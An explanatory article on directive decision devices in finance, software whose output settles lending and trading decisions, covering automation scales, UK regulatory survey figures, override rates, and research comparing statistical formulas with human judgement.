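# Directive decision devices in finance: when the machine decides and people carry it out

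## What a directive decision device is

A directive decision device is a computer system whose output settles a decision, so that any person involved only carries it out. If a bank's loan-scoring software rejects an application and no employee has the authority to reverse the rejection, the bank is using a directive decision device. If an underwriter (the employee who decides whether to lend, how much and on what terms) sees the software's result and then makes the decision herself, the bank is using decision support, which informs or advises the person deciding. The code can be identical in both cases, so a manager can turn decision support into a directive device by withdrawing the underwriter's authority to disagree with the result.

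The term comes from information systems research, the study of how organisations use computers. In *Prospects for the Employment of Directive Decision Devices in Financial Applications*, Blue, Andoh-Baidoo and Sutherland (2006) distinguished directive decision devices from expert systems, decision support systems and knowledge management systems, which are all meant to help a human user decide. Directive decision devices would work as "entirely autonomous decision agents" and could therefore displace the people who now decide. The researchers called the class "prospective" and proposed to explore which financial management work a firm could hand over to it.

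Four years later, in *Directive Decision Devices*, Blue and Andoh-Baidoo (2010) argued that in some situations "responsibility might better be invested in a computer program" than in a person. They pointed to several such situations in financial management and suggested how to equip a device to handle them on its own. Neither paper's abstract names a particular financial task, and the only reason the 2010 abstract gives for preferring the program is "for some reason". The abstracts therefore show how the device is defined and where the research was heading, but not which tasks suit it.

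"Responsibility" can mean either making a decision or answering for its result. A program can take over the first but not the second, because it cannot pay a fine or explain itself to a regulator. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), a review of how banks delegate decisions to AI, treats accountability as the hardest layer of financial work to automate. A firm can remain accountable for decisions it has delegated to a program, and so can an employee who signs a decision she had no power to change.

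### Two forms

The 2006 definition describes a machine that displaces people, but in much of finance a person is still involved. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British financial firms, surveyed the industry's use of AI in 2024. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of the uses firms described involved some automated decision-making, while *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* puts the fully autonomous share at only 2 per cent. In the uses that were partly but not fully automated, someone still reads, signs, telephones or clicks, but the figures don't show whether that person decides anything.

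Directive decision devices come in two forms. In a fully automated decision, software makes the decision and carries it out, with no person involved in the individual case. In a human-executed decision, software makes the decision and a person signs it, communicates it or carries it out.

Older definitions tend to cover only full automation. In *Automating Business Decisions*, Power describes a decision automation system as one that removes the need for a human decision maker "in a specific decision situation". Inputs and events trigger business rules, then the program "makes" a choice (the quotation marks are his) and starts the action itself. His reference to a specific situation is worth keeping because a lending system may decide refusals but only advise on the interest rate. The label therefore applies to a particular decision, not to a whole bank or model.

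Newer scales for AI agents (software that plans and takes a series of steps towards a goal) separate the roles more finely. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four levels of authority:

| Level | Credit | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieve credit data | Retrieve market data |
| Recommend | Recommend terms | Propose trades |
| Act with approval | Issue approved terms | Submit approved orders |
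| Act autonomously | Approve, deny or price | Execute and adapt |

That table has no row for decisions that software makes and people carry out. When an agent acts with approval, a person decides and the software executes. The roles are reversed when a clerk posts a refusal that the software has determined. Approval can be nominal, though, if the approver has no practical way to withhold it.

Private individuals mostly make the final decision themselves. *From Information to Delegation* (2026) sorts consumers' financial conversations with AI by whether the AI informs a decision, shapes it or acts on it. The AI acted in at most 0.3 per cent of the chat segments, and nearly all of those were instructions for budgeting and tracking tasks. It gave advice that shaped a decision in about half of the segments or more. So far, it is firms that arrange directive use, for their customers and their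 staff.

### One loan application

Suppose an applicant asks a bank for an unsecured loan of $15,000. The bank's model estimates each applicant's probability of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 6 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the sequence is ordinary.

**Data.** The applicant states her income and employment, and the software fetches her credit record. She can change the outcome by correcting an error. The loan officer can also change it by requesting a missing payslip or choosing how to enter an irregular income. An officer who has learned which entries raise the score can steer the result without formally disagreeing with it. Soft information is what the officer learns that never enters the model's data, such as the fact that a gap in employment came from nursing a parent and will not recur.

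**Score.** The software turns the data into an estimate, here 6.3 per cent. The people who built the model set that calculation months earlier, and whoever retrains the model can change it, but nobody who handles the file can. In Han's experiment on credit data, a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the policy threshold, although the applicant had done nothing differently. Banks use the term "model risk" for the wider danger of losses because a model is wrong or because someone uses it in conditions its builders did not plan for.

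The **cutoff** is the score or estimated default probability at which the system's answer changes from approve to refuse. If credit managers set it at 6 per cent for everybody, an applicant at 6.3 per cent is refused. An underwriter may be able to override the system, which means departing from its output in a single case. Discretion is the authority a firm gives its staff to do this. If the underwriter has no discretion, the decision is final once the cutoff is applied, whatever people do afterwards.

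**Offer.** If the estimate had been 5.7 per cent, the system would have looked up an amount and an interest rate. Some banks let an officer lower the rate within a set range, even when the officer has no say in whether to make the loan.

A refusal is fully automated if software sends the letter, and human-executed if an officer signs it and telephones the applicant. The two are equivalent for the applicant unless the officer can reopen the case. The applicant can complain, but that helps only if the complaint reaches someone with the authority to change the decision.

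The letter also has to give a reason for the refusal, but Han points out that an auditor who holds only the refreshed model can neither reproduce the old refusal nor explain it. Han calls this shortfall a verifiability gap, defined as the verification that a given amount of delegated authority requires minus the verification that the firm's retained evidence can supply, or zero if the evidence suffices. An agent that only summarises a file for an underwriter needs little of that evidence, but the same agent needs much more if it has the authority to refuse, because there is then no underwriter who made the decision and can explain it.

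### One trade

A trade passes through a similar chain, much faster. Suppose a fund runs a model that forecasts share prices.

**Signal.** The model forecasts that one share will rise 0.8 per cent over five days. Trading costs are 0.3 per cent, and the fund's rule is to buy whenever the forecast exceeds the costs by a set margin. The researchers and managers who chose the model and the margin could have changed this result. In a system of several AI agents, the engineers who arranged the agents could have changed it too. Han calls this arrangement a hidden layer of policy, because changing when each agent acts, and on what information, can change the financial action while the underlying model stays the same.

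**Order.** A sizing rule converts the signal into an order for 20,000 shares at no more than $50.10. A portfolio manager may be free to shrink or cancel the order, but in a fund that has promised its investors to follow the rules, her only role may be to release it. Risk software can also block an order that breaches a limit, but that isn't an override in the sense used here, because one program is stopping another.

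**Routing.** Further software splits the order into pieces and sends them to different exchanges. A trader can pause the process, switch to a slower method or cancel the remaining pieces, but she cannot weigh each routing decision, because hundreds of pieces may go out before she has read the first one.

The **fill** completes the trade by matching the fund's order with another party's. Nobody at the fund can then change the trade, but the exchange sometimes can. Shneiderman (2020) observes in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that market managers with adequate trade logs can often repair the damage after sudden crashes set off by fast trading algorithms. A bank can similarly reverse a wrongful loan refusal, though the applicant may have lost the house by then.

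People also carry out this trade by hand. The model prints a list of orders each morning, and a trader types them in unchanged.

Some writers on AI agents would not count either version as autonomous. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for agents that buy and pay, reserves "autonomous financial agent" for software that runs on large language models, holds assets or payment credentials, and plans and executes transactions without a person approving each one. This excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules, tools that wait for human confirmation, and chatbots that only advise. The definition makes sense for a study of security, because a flexible agent opens up new attacks. But the technology does not matter to the question of who settles a decision, since a fixed rule that sends its own orders leaves a trader as little say as a language model would.

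Language models let one system cover more steps. According to *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), automation is moving from single models that predict to systems that run a whole workflow, from interpreting data to using outside tools. A fund that once had a person between signal and order, and another between order and routing, may end up with neither. It would then have moved from decision support to full automation without anyone deciding at any one point that it should.

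### Telling direction from support

Job titles and policy manuals do not reliably show which of the two a firm is practising. Nearly every bank can say that it keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before an individual decision takes effect, but the phrase covers both the underwriter who can refuse to sign and the clerk who cannot. Three questions distinguish the two practices more reliably.

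*May the person depart from the output?* This depends first on whether staff have written authority to depart from it, and then on how hard that authority is to use. An underwriter who must write a memo, get a second signature and explain herself at the end of the month has less discretion than the manual gives her. Some firms might also let staff refuse applicants whom the system approves but not approve applicants whom it refuses. The system is then a directive device only when it refuses an applicant, and its approvals are decision support.

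*Does the person have other information, and enough time to use it?* Someone who sees only the score has no basis for disagreeing with it. She needs soft information, documents the model did not use, or at least the inputs and a sense of how they produced the result. She also needs minutes rather than seconds. Shneiderman counts portfolio management among the activities in which alert decision makers may have time to reflect on a recommendation, consult colleagues or probe further. Order routing is too fast for that, and *Automated decision-making* (2022), a conceptual paper that compares humans in, on and out of the loop, counts speed among the traits that favour leaving the human out. Even with information and time, a person can still follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, a tendency called automation bias.

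*Does the outcome change when only the score changes?* This is the most telling of the three tests because it is based on results instead of rules. A bank could run it by giving underwriters copies of the same file with different scores attached. Where it cannot, it can compare applicants just on either side of the cutoff. If 96 per cent of applicants at 5.9 per cent estimated risk get a loan and only 4 per cent of those at 6.1 per cent do, the system's answer determines about 92 in every 100 cases near the cutoff, because the two groups hardly differ in anything a careful underwriter would care about. If the shares were 70 and 55 per cent, the answer would still matter, but other factors would determine most cases.

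That comparison covers only applicants near the cutoff, and underwriters may use their judgment further away from it, on large or unusual loans. It also fails if officers adjust entries to push favoured applicants over the cutoff, because the groups on either side are then no longer alike. A sharp jump also does not explain why people follow the score. They may not be allowed to override it, or they may be allowed to but never do. The device is directive in practice either way, but a firm that wanted to change this would need a different remedy in each case.

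Lawyers use a related idea called meaningful human involvement, which holds that a person's part in a decision counts only if they can really affect the outcome. The European Union's highest court partly followed this idea in its SCHUFA ruling, where it treated a credit score as the decision itself when a lender draws strongly on it.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing

The easiest statistic for firms to produce is the share of cases in which staff overrode the system. A low share proves neither that staff have stopped scrutinizing its decisions nor that the model is good, though a firm's managers may prefer the second interpretation.

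Two banks can report the same override rate even if their underwriters catch very different numbers of the model's errors. Suppose each bank has 1,000 applications, a model that is wrong about 20 of them, and 20 overrides, a rate of 2 per cent. At one bank, underwriters read every file and catch all 20 errors. At the other, they have a minute per file and no information beyond the score, and their overrides are more or less random. On average, random overrides would correct 2 per cent of the errors, or 0.4 of the 20, and reverse 19.6 correct decisions.

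An override rate near zero is just as ambiguous, because staff may agree with a good model or be unable to disagree with a bad one. To tell which, a bank can test how staff behave when the model is wrong by slipping in files with deliberate errors, such as an income with a digit missing, and counting how many come back corrected. It can also check how loans turned out when staff departed from the model's output. Whether the bank should want more overrides is a separate question, which depends on what information its staff have that the model lacks.

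### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers had been sorting out who does what between people and computers long before anyone wrote about directive devices in finance. The scale that later writers borrowed most comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on operating underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms by remote control. In its usual summary the scale has ten levels:

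1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead.
7. It goes ahead, then always informs the person.
8. It informs the person only on request.
9. It informs the person only if its own program so determines.
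10. It chooses and acts on its own, and takes no account of the person.

A fully automated loan refusal sits at level 7 or above. A refusal that an officer is required to sign is harder to place, because the scale has no level at which the computer chooses and a person carries out the choice. The person chooses at every level up to 4, and the computer carries out the decision from level 5 on. A bank that shows its officers a single answer on a screen looks like level 4, where the computer only makes a suggestion, even if the officers have no authority to do anything else, so grading the bank by this scale overstates their part in the decision.

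Splitting the work into stages removes the difficulty. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the signed refusal, the first three stages are heavily automated and a person carries out the last. When a portfolio manager chooses an order and software sends it, a person does the third stage and a machine does the fourth. Parasuraman and his colleagues also warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. An officer who once judged applicants may now spend the day explaining a computer's refusals to them, which takes different skills and gives her fewer chances to learn what a bad loan looks like.

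Shneiderman objects to the ladder because he says it makes designers believe that more automation must mean less human control. In his view the two are separate dimensions, and a good design can score high on both. In his scheme, computer autonomy, meaning high automation and low human control, suits predictable, well-understood tasks and those that leave no time for a person to act, such as firing an airbag. He warns against excessive automation, as in the Boeing 737 MAX. The designers of its flight-control software believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to switch it off. He also warns against too much human control, which is why an interlock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust in mid-air.

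Shneiderman's argument works well for a bank's lending as a whole. A bank can automate the gathering and scoring of data, show underwriters how each result arose and let them change it. For a single application, however, there is still a trade-off between automation and human control, because the underwriter either can reverse a refusal or cannot. Using a directive decision device means choosing high automation and low control for that application, and Shneiderman's criterion of predictability suggests when that choice is defensible. Small consumer loans, which banks make by the thousand on similar data, are close to a predictable task, but a loan to an unusual business is not.

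These schemes describe how designers divide the work, but people may not behave as the division implies. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another human factors specialist, agreed with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ frustratingly from real life. Two banks could automate the same stages to the same levels and provide the same override button, yet differ in whether anyone presses it when the model is wrong.

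## Surveys and company filings: how much firms say they have automated

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked British financial firms in 2024 and 2026 how much authority their AI systems have. The figure for the most autonomous category was 2 per cent both times, but the two figures measure different things, and neither is the share of decisions that software makes.

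### British firms in 2024

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks. It counts use cases, which are separate applications of AI such as a fraud filter or a customer chatbot. Of all use cases, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making. That share includes the 2 per cent that were fully autonomous and another 2 per cent that were automated with "dynamic models" (presumably models that keep learning while in use).

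Semi-autonomous systems were a larger group. They make a range of decisions on their own, but their designers intend a person to oversee the critical or ambiguous ones. The regulators put them at "24% of those", which would be about 13 per cent of all uses if "those" means the 55 per cent. But the neighbouring figures are shares of all uses, so the 24 per cent may be as well. If the categories do not overlap, between 27 and 38 per cent of all uses involved some automated decision-making but belonged to none of the three named groups.

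A model that refuses every loan applicant above a fixed cutoff is fully autonomous if autonomy means that no person takes part, but it has almost no autonomy if the word means freedom to choose. Two banks with the same software could therefore put it in different categories in good faith.

The regulators also asked firms to rate each use's materiality, or impact. The rating was based on measures of size, such as the money or number of customers involved, and on the use's importance to business decisions and the firm's solvency. Firms rated 62 per cent of uses low, 22 per cent medium and 16 per cent high. High ratings were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking, while low and medium ratings were concentrated in operations and IT.

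The regulators break materiality down by business area, supplier and type of model, but not by degree of autonomy, so their figures don't show how many of the fully autonomous uses were also highly material. With 2 per cent of uses fully autonomous and 16 per cent highly material, the fully autonomous uses could all be highly material, such as approving insurance claims, or all be minor, such as sorting help-desk tickets.

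### British firms in 2026

The current figures come from the fourth survey in the series, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about AI agents. Those 105 firms reported these roles for their agents:

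| Role of the agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one firm can use agents in several roles. The last row, which the regulators call broad autonomy, covers about two firms. No more than 9 per cent, or about nine firms, expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16 per cent of firms, or 34 per cent including planned deployments.

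The 2 per cent figures for 2024 and 2026 can't show whether automation changed, because the first is a share of uses and the second is a share of firms and covers only agents. In the 2026 figure, a bank with one broadly autonomous agent among 300 systems counts as much as a lender that has handed every decision to agents. The share of firms using any AI rose from 75 to 86 per cent, but those figures are also hard to compare because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. The 2026 survey was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), a law firm's notice to its clients, so the results describe the firms that chose to answer.

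The second row of the table is more relevant to directive decision devices than the last. An agent that refuses every applicant whose risk of default is above 6 per cent acts within predefined rules and has no broad autonomy, but its decisions are final if nobody may reverse them. The 46 per cent isn't the share of firms with directive devices, because an agent acting within such rules might only file documents or restart servers.

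The survey has no separate category for decisions that a machine makes and people carry out. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), another law firm's digest, reports that most agents recommend actions while people "retain responsibility for decisions and execution". That description would fit both an employee who carries out every recommendation unchanged and one who rejects half of them.

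Because the questions were about agents, they also did not cover older software. A bank can truthfully answer that its agents only support decisions while a conventional scoring model, installed years earlier, rejects thousands of applicants a week. In 2024 the most common type of model by far, at 32 per cent of all uses, was gradient boosting, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees and does not involve language models.

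### What banks expect by 2031

Surveys by firms that sell software or advice give a much bolder picture. Gibson (2026) reports in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, a research business of the Financial Times group, with the software companies SAS and Microsoft. It found that 76 per cent of the banks expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031.

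That is a loosely worded forecast. "At scale" could mean every consumer loan or one busy product, and "risk and credit decisions" could include fraud alerts and exposure limits as well as lending. An executive who expects software to block suspicious card payments on its own could agree without expecting it to reject any mortgage applications.

Of the 300 banks in the study, 299 already use AI in credit and risk decision-making, 82 per cent use generative AI for decisions and 41 per cent use agentic AI. These figures also do not separate decision support from direction, because a bank uses AI "for" a decision whether the software summarises the file or rejects the applicant.

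SAS and Microsoft both have a commercial interest in the results. SAS has a division that sells risk, fraud and compliance software, whose vice-president comments on the results in Gibson's article, and the study's main message is that banks' ambitions have outrun their controls. Only 18 per cent of the banks have fully operational governance processes for AI, and 42 per cent have no defined way to switch off a model that crosses preset limits. The numbers may still be right, but the 76 per cent deserves less weight than a figure from a body with nothing to gain from a high number.

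The consultancy EY found even more delegation in *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), which draws on 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. Of these, 41 per cent said their organisations already let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21 per cent said they let agents initiate financial transactions. By comparison, at most 9 per cent of British financial firms have or plan agents for trades, payments or customer outcomes.

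Part of the gap must come from the sample, since EY asked organisations of every kind and finance is more tightly regulated than most sectors. The wording probably accounts for more of it. "Make or approve" covers an agent that clears an invoice before a manager releases the money, whereas the British category of broad autonomy applies only when people have little involvement as the agent acts. The answers may also depend on who is asking, since a bank has reason to choose the cautious category when its own supervisor asks, while an executive answering a consultancy has reason to sound up to date.

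### Counting uses and counting decisions

Suppose a bank reports 50 uses of AI, and three of them touch lending. The figures are invented.

| Use | Number of uses | Credit decisions a year | Amount applied for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software approves or refuses credit cards | 1 | 450,000 | £1.35 billion |
| Software recommends on mortgages and an underwriter signs | 1 | 40,000 | £10 billion |
| Software summarises business loan files and a manager decides | 1 | 10,000 | £1 billion |
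| Drafting, search, coding and other office work | 47 | 0 | 0 |

The bank reports 2 per cent because one of its 50 uses is fully autonomous. Software alone settles 90 per cent of its credit decisions, or 450,000 of 500,000. These are card applications, and they make up 11 per cent of the £12.35 billion that customers applied for. A regulator worried about wrongful refusals would want the share of decisions, while one worried about the bank's solvency would start with the share of value.

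If the mortgage underwriters sign whatever the software recommends, software determines 98 per cent of the decisions and 92 per cent of the money. The bank still reports 2 per cent, because a person signs every mortgage.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. A second bank might have ten fully autonomous uses out of 50, all ten for sorting emails and help-desk requests. It would report that 20 per cent of its uses were fully autonomous, even though it had automated no lending decisions.

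Shares based on counts of uses also change with the mix of software. If the first bank gives its staff 50 new drafting tools, its fully autonomous share falls from 2 per cent to 1, even though it still uses the same software to refuse the same card applicants. Something like this may be happening across the industry. Foundation models (large general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots) made up 17 per cent of reported uses in 2024, and generative AI made up 56 per cent of reported systems in 2026. The categories aren't identical, but the growth is large enough to dilute any share measured against the total.

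A few big firms dominate such totals as well. In 2024 the median firm expected to go from nine uses to 21 within three years, while the median among large international banks was already 49. Lewis Silkin reports that by 2026 the ten respondents with the most systems held 43 per cent of all those reported, and that ten respondents held 62 per cent of the highly material ones. The national figure could therefore shift if a few compliance departments labelled their software differently.

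*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* says the 2 per cent figure for 2024 is consistent with the view that institutions automate pieces of work faster than they delegate final responsibility. The figure is equally consistent with the first bank in the example, where software makes the final decision in nine out of ten credit cases.

### Loan counts in company reports

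A lender's annual report can come closer than a survey to measuring how much the lender has automated, because a lender can count loans. Companies also have more reason to be careful in a filed report than in a survey, since investors can sue over misleading statements. But the company chooses how to define its automation rate, and auditors do not usually vouch for operating measures of this kind.

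The share of work a company reports as automated depends heavily on what it divides by. An online lender might receive 100,000 applications in a year. Its software refuses 60,000 immediately, and the other 40,000 become loans, 30,000 without any employee taking part and 10,000 after a clerk has checked a payslip. The lender could truthfully announce that 75 per cent of its loans were fully automated. Counting the refusals as well, no employee took part in 90 per cent of applications. A percentage of completed loans leaves out all the refused applicants, who most need someone with the power to reconsider.

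The payslip checks show a second difficulty. If the clerk can only confirm that the document matches the form, the software's rule still decides those 10,000 cases once the data are correct. This kind of automation rate measures how much labour the lender has saved, but is little guide to who has the authority to decide the loans that still take some labour.

A company that arranges loans for banks may call a loan fully automated when none of its own staff took part, even if an employee of the bank that funds the loan reviewed it.

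### Roles on paper

Survey answers describe the role a firm has assigned to a person rather than what the person does. The 2024 definition of a semi-autonomous system depends on what the system's designers intended, and a manager filling in a questionnaire is more likely to consult the documentation than to test whether anyone steps in in critical cases.

The good practices the FCA published in October 2026 included meaningful human oversight, as opposed to a box-ticking exercise, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants in discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025 challenged the idea of a human in the loop because of the spread of agents. Several wanted risk managers to put more effort into testing and monitoring what whole systems produce. If firms moved that way, a survey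 that asks whether a person approves each action would miss much of the control they rely on.

Some firms may not know how much they have automated. In the 2024 survey, 46 per cent of the firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI they had, and 34 per cent said they understood it completely. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to models bought from outside suppliers. The share of reported systems bought this way has since risen from 33 to 39 per cent, and the share of highly material ones from 35 to 53 per cent. Legal 500 reports that 81 per cent of respondents relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms for highly material systems from suppliers. When such a bank reports how much its software decides, it may be repeating what the supplier told it.

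The regulators could get a better answer by counting individual decisions. They could ask each firm to state, for each of its ten most material systems, how many decisions the system produced in a year, how many a person reviewed before they took effect, and how many the reviewer changed. The last number would be as ambiguous as any override rate, but the first two would at least help regulators distinguish a bank whose software refuses 450,000 people from one whose software sorts the post.

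## Theory: when staff should be able to override the machine

Letting staff override a model is worthwhile only if their good overrides outweigh their bad ones. Psychologists have compared trained people with simple formulas for about a century, and the formulas have mostly done better. Economists have since added that the authority to decide affects how hard people work. Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, have found that this authority also affects who takes the blame.

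### The case for a binding rule

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a specialist or a formula predicts better when both have the same information. He limited the question to predictions with a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner on parole will offend again. Predicting whether a borrower will default is the same kind of problem.

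The formulas could be very crude. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes how the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored parole candidates in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess gave each man a 0 or a 1 on 21 factors, such as whether he had ever held a job, and added them up. Predictions from this total that a man was unlikely to violate parole were right 86 per cent of the time, against 85 and 80 per cent for two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man was likely to violate parole were right 51 per cent of the time, against 30 and 51 per cent. The formula therefore did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each kind of prediction, and it produced a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

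Recht also reports two later reviews of such comparisons, in which specialists often matched the formula but seldom beat it. In one review of 136 predictions, the formula was clearly better in 46 per cent, the two were close in 48 per cent, and the specialist was clearly better in fewer than 6 per cent. In the other, of 48 predictions, the corresponding shares were 52, 38 and 10 per cent.

Recht argues that this result follows almost entirely from how researchers score forecasts. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files and 12 of them default. A forecaster's penalty for each applicant is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where a default counts as 1 and repayment as 0. Forecasting 12 per cent for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.1056, and no other single forecast does better. If an officer instead gives half of them 2 per cent and half 22 per cent, on hunches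 unrelated to who defaults, her average penalty rises to about 0.1156. Her hunches can help only if they reflect information missing from the file, and Meehl's comparison excludes such information by giving both sides the same data.

Recht calls this a rigged game, because judging by averages determines in advance which method wins. Averages are still the right measure for a lender with thousands of small loans, since its profit depends on them. An applicant has only one loan at stake and may care more about whether someone looked at her case properly.

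Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the formula does not need carefully chosen weights. At the University of Oregon, an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and college selectivity correlated 0.48 with the ratings that graduate students later received from their teachers. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only 0.19, although just 23 students could be used for that comparison. Dawes explained that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining it, while a formula combines it the same way every time.

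One of Dawes's examples is a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers each used five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average they classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80 per cent correctly, and only nine officers did better. However, Dawes chose that ratio after the outcomes were known. A fairer comparison is with fitted linear models, which classified about 78 per cent correctly when tested on firms outside the data used to build them, a lead over the average officer of about two firms in 60. The officers also saw only the ratios, so the study measures how well they combine numbers and doesn't measure what they might learn from visiting a firm.

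### Information outside the file

Meehl accepted that a person may know something the formula leaves out. In his example, a table gives Professor Glotz a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Similarly, a loan officer might hear that an applicant's employer is about to close. Meehl's evidence applies when both sides have the same data, so it does not show that an officer with soft information like this would do worse than the formula.

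Meehl still wanted proof when a clinician insisted that a case was different. He proposed counting how often the clinician had been right when he said so before, and ignoring him if the actuarial table did better. Meehl ends the book by warning that "always the actuary will have the final word". A bank can apply the same test by recording each override and its reason before the outcome is known. Dawes recommended similar records to psychologists, because people readily remember the exceptions they spotted and forget the ones they imagined.

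A bank can use soft information without allowing overrides by having staff enter it into the model. Dawes describes a study in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a statistical model based on the coded features did. A bank could likewise have officers record why an applicant stopped working and let the model set the weight given to the reason. This works only for reasons common enough for the model to learn from, and it gives officers who want to approve a loan another entry to manipulate.

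The case for discretion is stronger when conditions change. A statistical rule relies on future borrowers resembling past ones, and Recht notes that such rules can quickly lose accuracy. Technology companies constantly retrain theirs, but some medical risk scores stay in use for decades even though they stop working well within years. During the pandemic, many lending models were used in conditions that their data had not covered. Loan officers won't necessarily do better at such times, since their experience of ordinary years may mislead them as badly as past data misleads the model. But an officer can infer that a restaurant with no customers will miss its payments before any defaults appear in the model's data.

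### What an override has to earn

Suppose a lender earns £300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses £2,700 on one that defaults. If the probability of default is *p*, the expected profit is 300 × (1 − *p*) − 2,700 × *p*, or 300 − 3,000*p*. That is positive when *p* is below 10 per cent, so the lender sets its cutoff there.

The model estimates that 12 per cent of one group of applicants would default. Lending to them would lose an average of £60 a loan, so the lender refuses them all. The estimate is correct for the group as a whole, but half its members default at a rate of 6 per cent and would earn the lender an average of £120 each. The other half default at 18 per cent and would lose it an average of £240 each. The model has no data that separates the two halves, but an officer who talks to the applicants may be able to tell them apart.

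If a share *s* of the loans she approves come from the safer half, the average profit is 120*s* − 240 × (1 − *s*), or 360*s* − 240. Her approvals are therefore profitable only if *s* is above two thirds. She has to be more than twice as likely to approve a safer applicant as a riskier one, because a loan to a riskier applicant loses, on average, twice what a loan to a safer one earns.

With 1,000 refused applicants, 500 of each kind, the results are as follows:

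| Officer | Safer applicants approved | Riskier applicants approved | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always tells them apart | 500 | 0 | £60,000 |
| Right 70% of the time | 350 | 150 | £6,000 |
| Right 60% of the time | 300 | 200 | −£12,000 |
| Approves everyone | 500 | 500 | −£60,000 |

An officer who is right 60 per cent of the time knows something the model does not, but she still loses the lender money. At 70 per cent she produces a gain, but a review cost of £10 a file would exceed it. If her pay depends on the number of loans she makes, she has a reason to approve everyone, whatever she knows about them, and that loses £60 a loan. A lender that wants to benefit from her judgement must change how it pays her before giving her discretion.

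The lender can check her record without knowing which half each borrower came from, because her approvals are profitable if fewer than 10 per cent of them default. But the check is slow, because at the break-even rate of 10 per cent, the number of defaults in 100 approvals would usually vary between 4 and 16 by chance. Pooling officers' records helps, and so does comparing automated with human underwriting directly, as a trial in auto lending did.

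Overrides are harder to check when the officer refuses someone the model would have approved, because the lender never sees whether that person would have repaid. An officer can therefore believe for her whole career that she is good at spotting bad borrowers, even if she isn't.

### Authority and effort

That calculation takes the officer's knowledge as given, but how much she learns may depend on whether she has the final say. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision. A boss with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate, but if she knows too little about his proposal, her best choice is often to approve it unchanged, which gives him real authority.

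Like that boss, an underwriter who may overrule a credit model but has two minutes for each file has formal authority, while the software's output determines what happens. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly conclude that people will delegate some decisions to machines even where human input would improve them. Slides on the same work describe "real machine authority", which can arise because a person's judgement worsens as she has more situations to watch. A bank can therefore turn decision support into a directive device by giving its underwriters more files.

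Aghion and Tirole's main result is that giving a subordinate formal authority involves a trade-off. The subordinate has more reason to gather information, because nobody can overrule him when he finds something, but the boss loses control when the two want different things. She should keep authority over matters she already knows well, since the subordinate's effort adds little there.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model a firm where an AI does the research instead of the boss. The AI finds the firm's best choice with some probability and otherwise finds nothing. An employee can also learn about the choices by putting in effort, but the one she prefers may not be best for the firm. The firm must give the final say to either the AI or the employee, and the other can only report what it has found.

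Some invented numbers show how their equations work. The firm's best choice is worth 100 to the firm, and the officer's favourite is worth 80. The AI finds the firm's best choice 60 per cent of the time. The officer gets half as much personal benefit from that choice as from her own favourite, and the cost of her effort rises with the square of the effort.

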